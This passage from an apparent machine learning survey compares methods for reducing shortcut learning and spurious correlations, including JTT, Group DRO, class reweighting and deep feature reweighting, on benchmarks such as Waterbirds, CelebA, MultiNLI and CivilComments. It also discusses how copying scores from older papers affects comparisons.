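Three of the four standard benchmarks have classes of very unequal size, so a method that reweights examples can score higher simply by correcting the imbalance. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested how much this correction helps in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They ran every method in the table themselves, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each dataset and repeating each combination five times. Class reweighting samples every class equally often. Group subsampling discards examples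 until every group is the size of the smallest.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
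| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, JTT's average lead over ordinary training is only 0.6 points, and class reweighting does better than both. JTT's scores on Waterbirds and CivilComments are close to the published ones, but ordinary training scores much higher than in Liu and colleagues' paper, where it reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Careful tuning probably accounts for much of this improvement, since Idrissi and colleagues searched a wide range of weight decays and also chose the stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy.

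Ordinary training is still risky for someone without group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, the average worst-group score fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 19.7 for JTT and 13.1 for class reweighting. Class reweighting would then score almost nine points higher than JTT. It also has two fewer settings to tune and takes about half as long per epoch.

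Class balancing cannot explain every gain, however. UrbanCars has 4,000 training images in each class, according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), yet JTT still reduced the accuracy drop when both cues were misleading from 69.2 to 40.1 points. Its error set must therefore have contained useful information about the shortcuts. Spectral decoupling had a slightly smaller drop, 36.1 points, by penalising the outputs without using a second network, so regularisation alone can match the benefit of finding hard examples.

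*Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a related result from fairness research, where the sensitive attributes are known. Most methods for tabular data became competitive with one another once each was tuned.

### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson developed deep feature reweighting, the last-layer method mentioned earlier. According to *Sebra* (2025), they found that ordinary training already captures attributes other than the bias, so training a new last layer on balanced data can be enough. Deep feature reweighting trains on the validation labels that JTT uses only for tuning, so its lead over JTT does not show that JTT's error set is poor.

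Retraining only the last layer was not enough when the data contained two shortcuts. Li and colleagues tested deep feature reweighting on UrbanCars with labels for both shortcuts, and its accuracy still dropped by 45.2 points when both were misleading. Group DRO, which also changes the features, dropped by 16.4 points. Group subsampling dropped by only 6.3 points, but its in-distribution accuracy was 71.1%. The smallest UrbanCars groups have about ten images each, so cutting all eight groups to the same size leaves about 80 training images.

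### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining on more data weakens some shortcuts but not all of them. Li and colleagues noticed that many photographs of cartons in ImageNet's training set have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Large image models lost much less. One version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, lost 4.5 points, compared with 6.1 for an ordinary network of similar design. The watermark still raised CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 points. The cause may be the pretraining data, since LAION, a web collection used to train other versions of CLIP, also contains cartons with watermarks.

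Reducing one shortcut can strengthen another in pretrained models too. SWAG is a model pretrained on 3.6 billion images. With a new last layer trained on ImageNet, its accuracy dropped by 19.8 points on drawings and other renditions, where texture is less useful, compared with 50.4 points for an ordinary network of the same design. But it relied more on the background, with a gap of 10.4 points compared with the ordinary network's 5.4. Training all of SWAG's layers on ImageNet instead gave a background gap of 4.4 points, so how a pretrained model is adapted matters as well as its data.

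LfF, JTT and EIIL did not stop a ResNet-50 from relying on a watermark to recognize cartons. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points with ordinary training, 36 with LfF and 32 with JTT. EIIL reduced the gain to 24 points but lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by almost five points. These runs changed only the last layer, so the full methods may do better. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists shortcut mitigation in pretrained and fine-tuned models as an open problem.

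### Text classifiers in 2026

In *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava compared several methods on the language models BERT and the more extensively pretrained RoBERTa. They had a language model propose surface patterns as short programs, such as a test for negation words in the hypothesis, rather than giving the methods a list of known biases. The researchers kept patterns that were statistically related to the label in two separate parts of the data. They then had a language model remove each pattern from real examples while keeping the correct answer the same, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed.

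Of ten patterns that the procedure found in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The procedure also found patterns that predicted the label in two sets of film reviews, but the classifier did not rely on any of the 13 that could be tested. Debiasing against such patterns barely changed accuracy on one of the two sets.

The next table gives accuracy on HANS and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. The weighted product is a product of experts with extra weight on rare combinations of label and pattern.

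| Accuracy (%) | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Weighted product | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | – | – | 71.8 | 72.1 |

Replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised HANS accuracy by 22 points, more than any debiasing method gained on BERT. On CivilComments, the same change lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.3 points. Better pretraining may help a model use word order, which HANS tests, but it does not train the model to ignore a real association between identity terms and toxic comments in the training data.

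The best debiasing method also changed with the task. Deep feature reweighting performed best on CivilComments but no better than ordinary training on language inference. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer cannot correct patterns of sentence structure spread across three classes.

Better pattern discovery did not help every method. On CivilComments with BERT, deep feature reweighting scored 71.8% with the patterns from *UNMASK* and 68.2% with single words that had passed the same statistical tests. A product of experts scored 66.0% with the *UNMASK* patterns and 69.3% with simple word statistics. With the *UNMASK* patterns, it was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities but less accurate on toxic ones.

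JTT lowered accuracy on SNLI from 80.1% to 75.4% with BERT and from 84.3% to 81.9% with RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of the CivilComments comparison because BERT made too few errors, about 3%, for the method to converge. Liu and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both got JTT to work on CivilComments, so the problem probably came from the training set-up, for example the point at which the first stage stopped.

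### Copied and re-run scores

New papers often compare their results with scores copied from older papers. The comparison table for D2CP, for example, lists results from a large pretrained vision transformer beside JTT's scores from 2021. Zhao and colleagues ran JTT themselves only where no published score was available, such as on MetaShift. *UNMASK* also copies the 70.1% score it reports for deep feature reweighting with human group labels on CivilComments, so its claim to match human labels is not based on a comparison under a single protocol.

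*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), which proposes a way to debias a trained network without changing its parameters, also marks its JTT, Group DRO and deep feature reweighting scores as copied. Those scores come from a ResNet-50, while its own Waterbirds model is a smaller ResNet-18. After ordinary training, that ResNet-18 had a worst-group accuracy of 45.9%, compared with 85.5% for Idrissi and colleagues' ResNet-50. This gap of about 40 points between two baselines is much larger than most of the gains such tables are used to demonstrate.

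Rerunning the older methods can change their ranking. Liu and colleagues found that JTT did better than LfF on Waterbirds. But in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), LfF improved the worst-group accuracy of PIP-Net, an interpretable image classifier, on Waterbirds and MetaShift, while JTT brought no meaningful improvement. The two studies used different networks and tuned LfF differently, with exponents of 0.9 and 0.95 in the 2025 runs and 0.5 in Liu and colleagues' search.

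None of these comparisons includes ReBias or CGN, so the main independent evidence on those two methods is still the reproductions described earlier.
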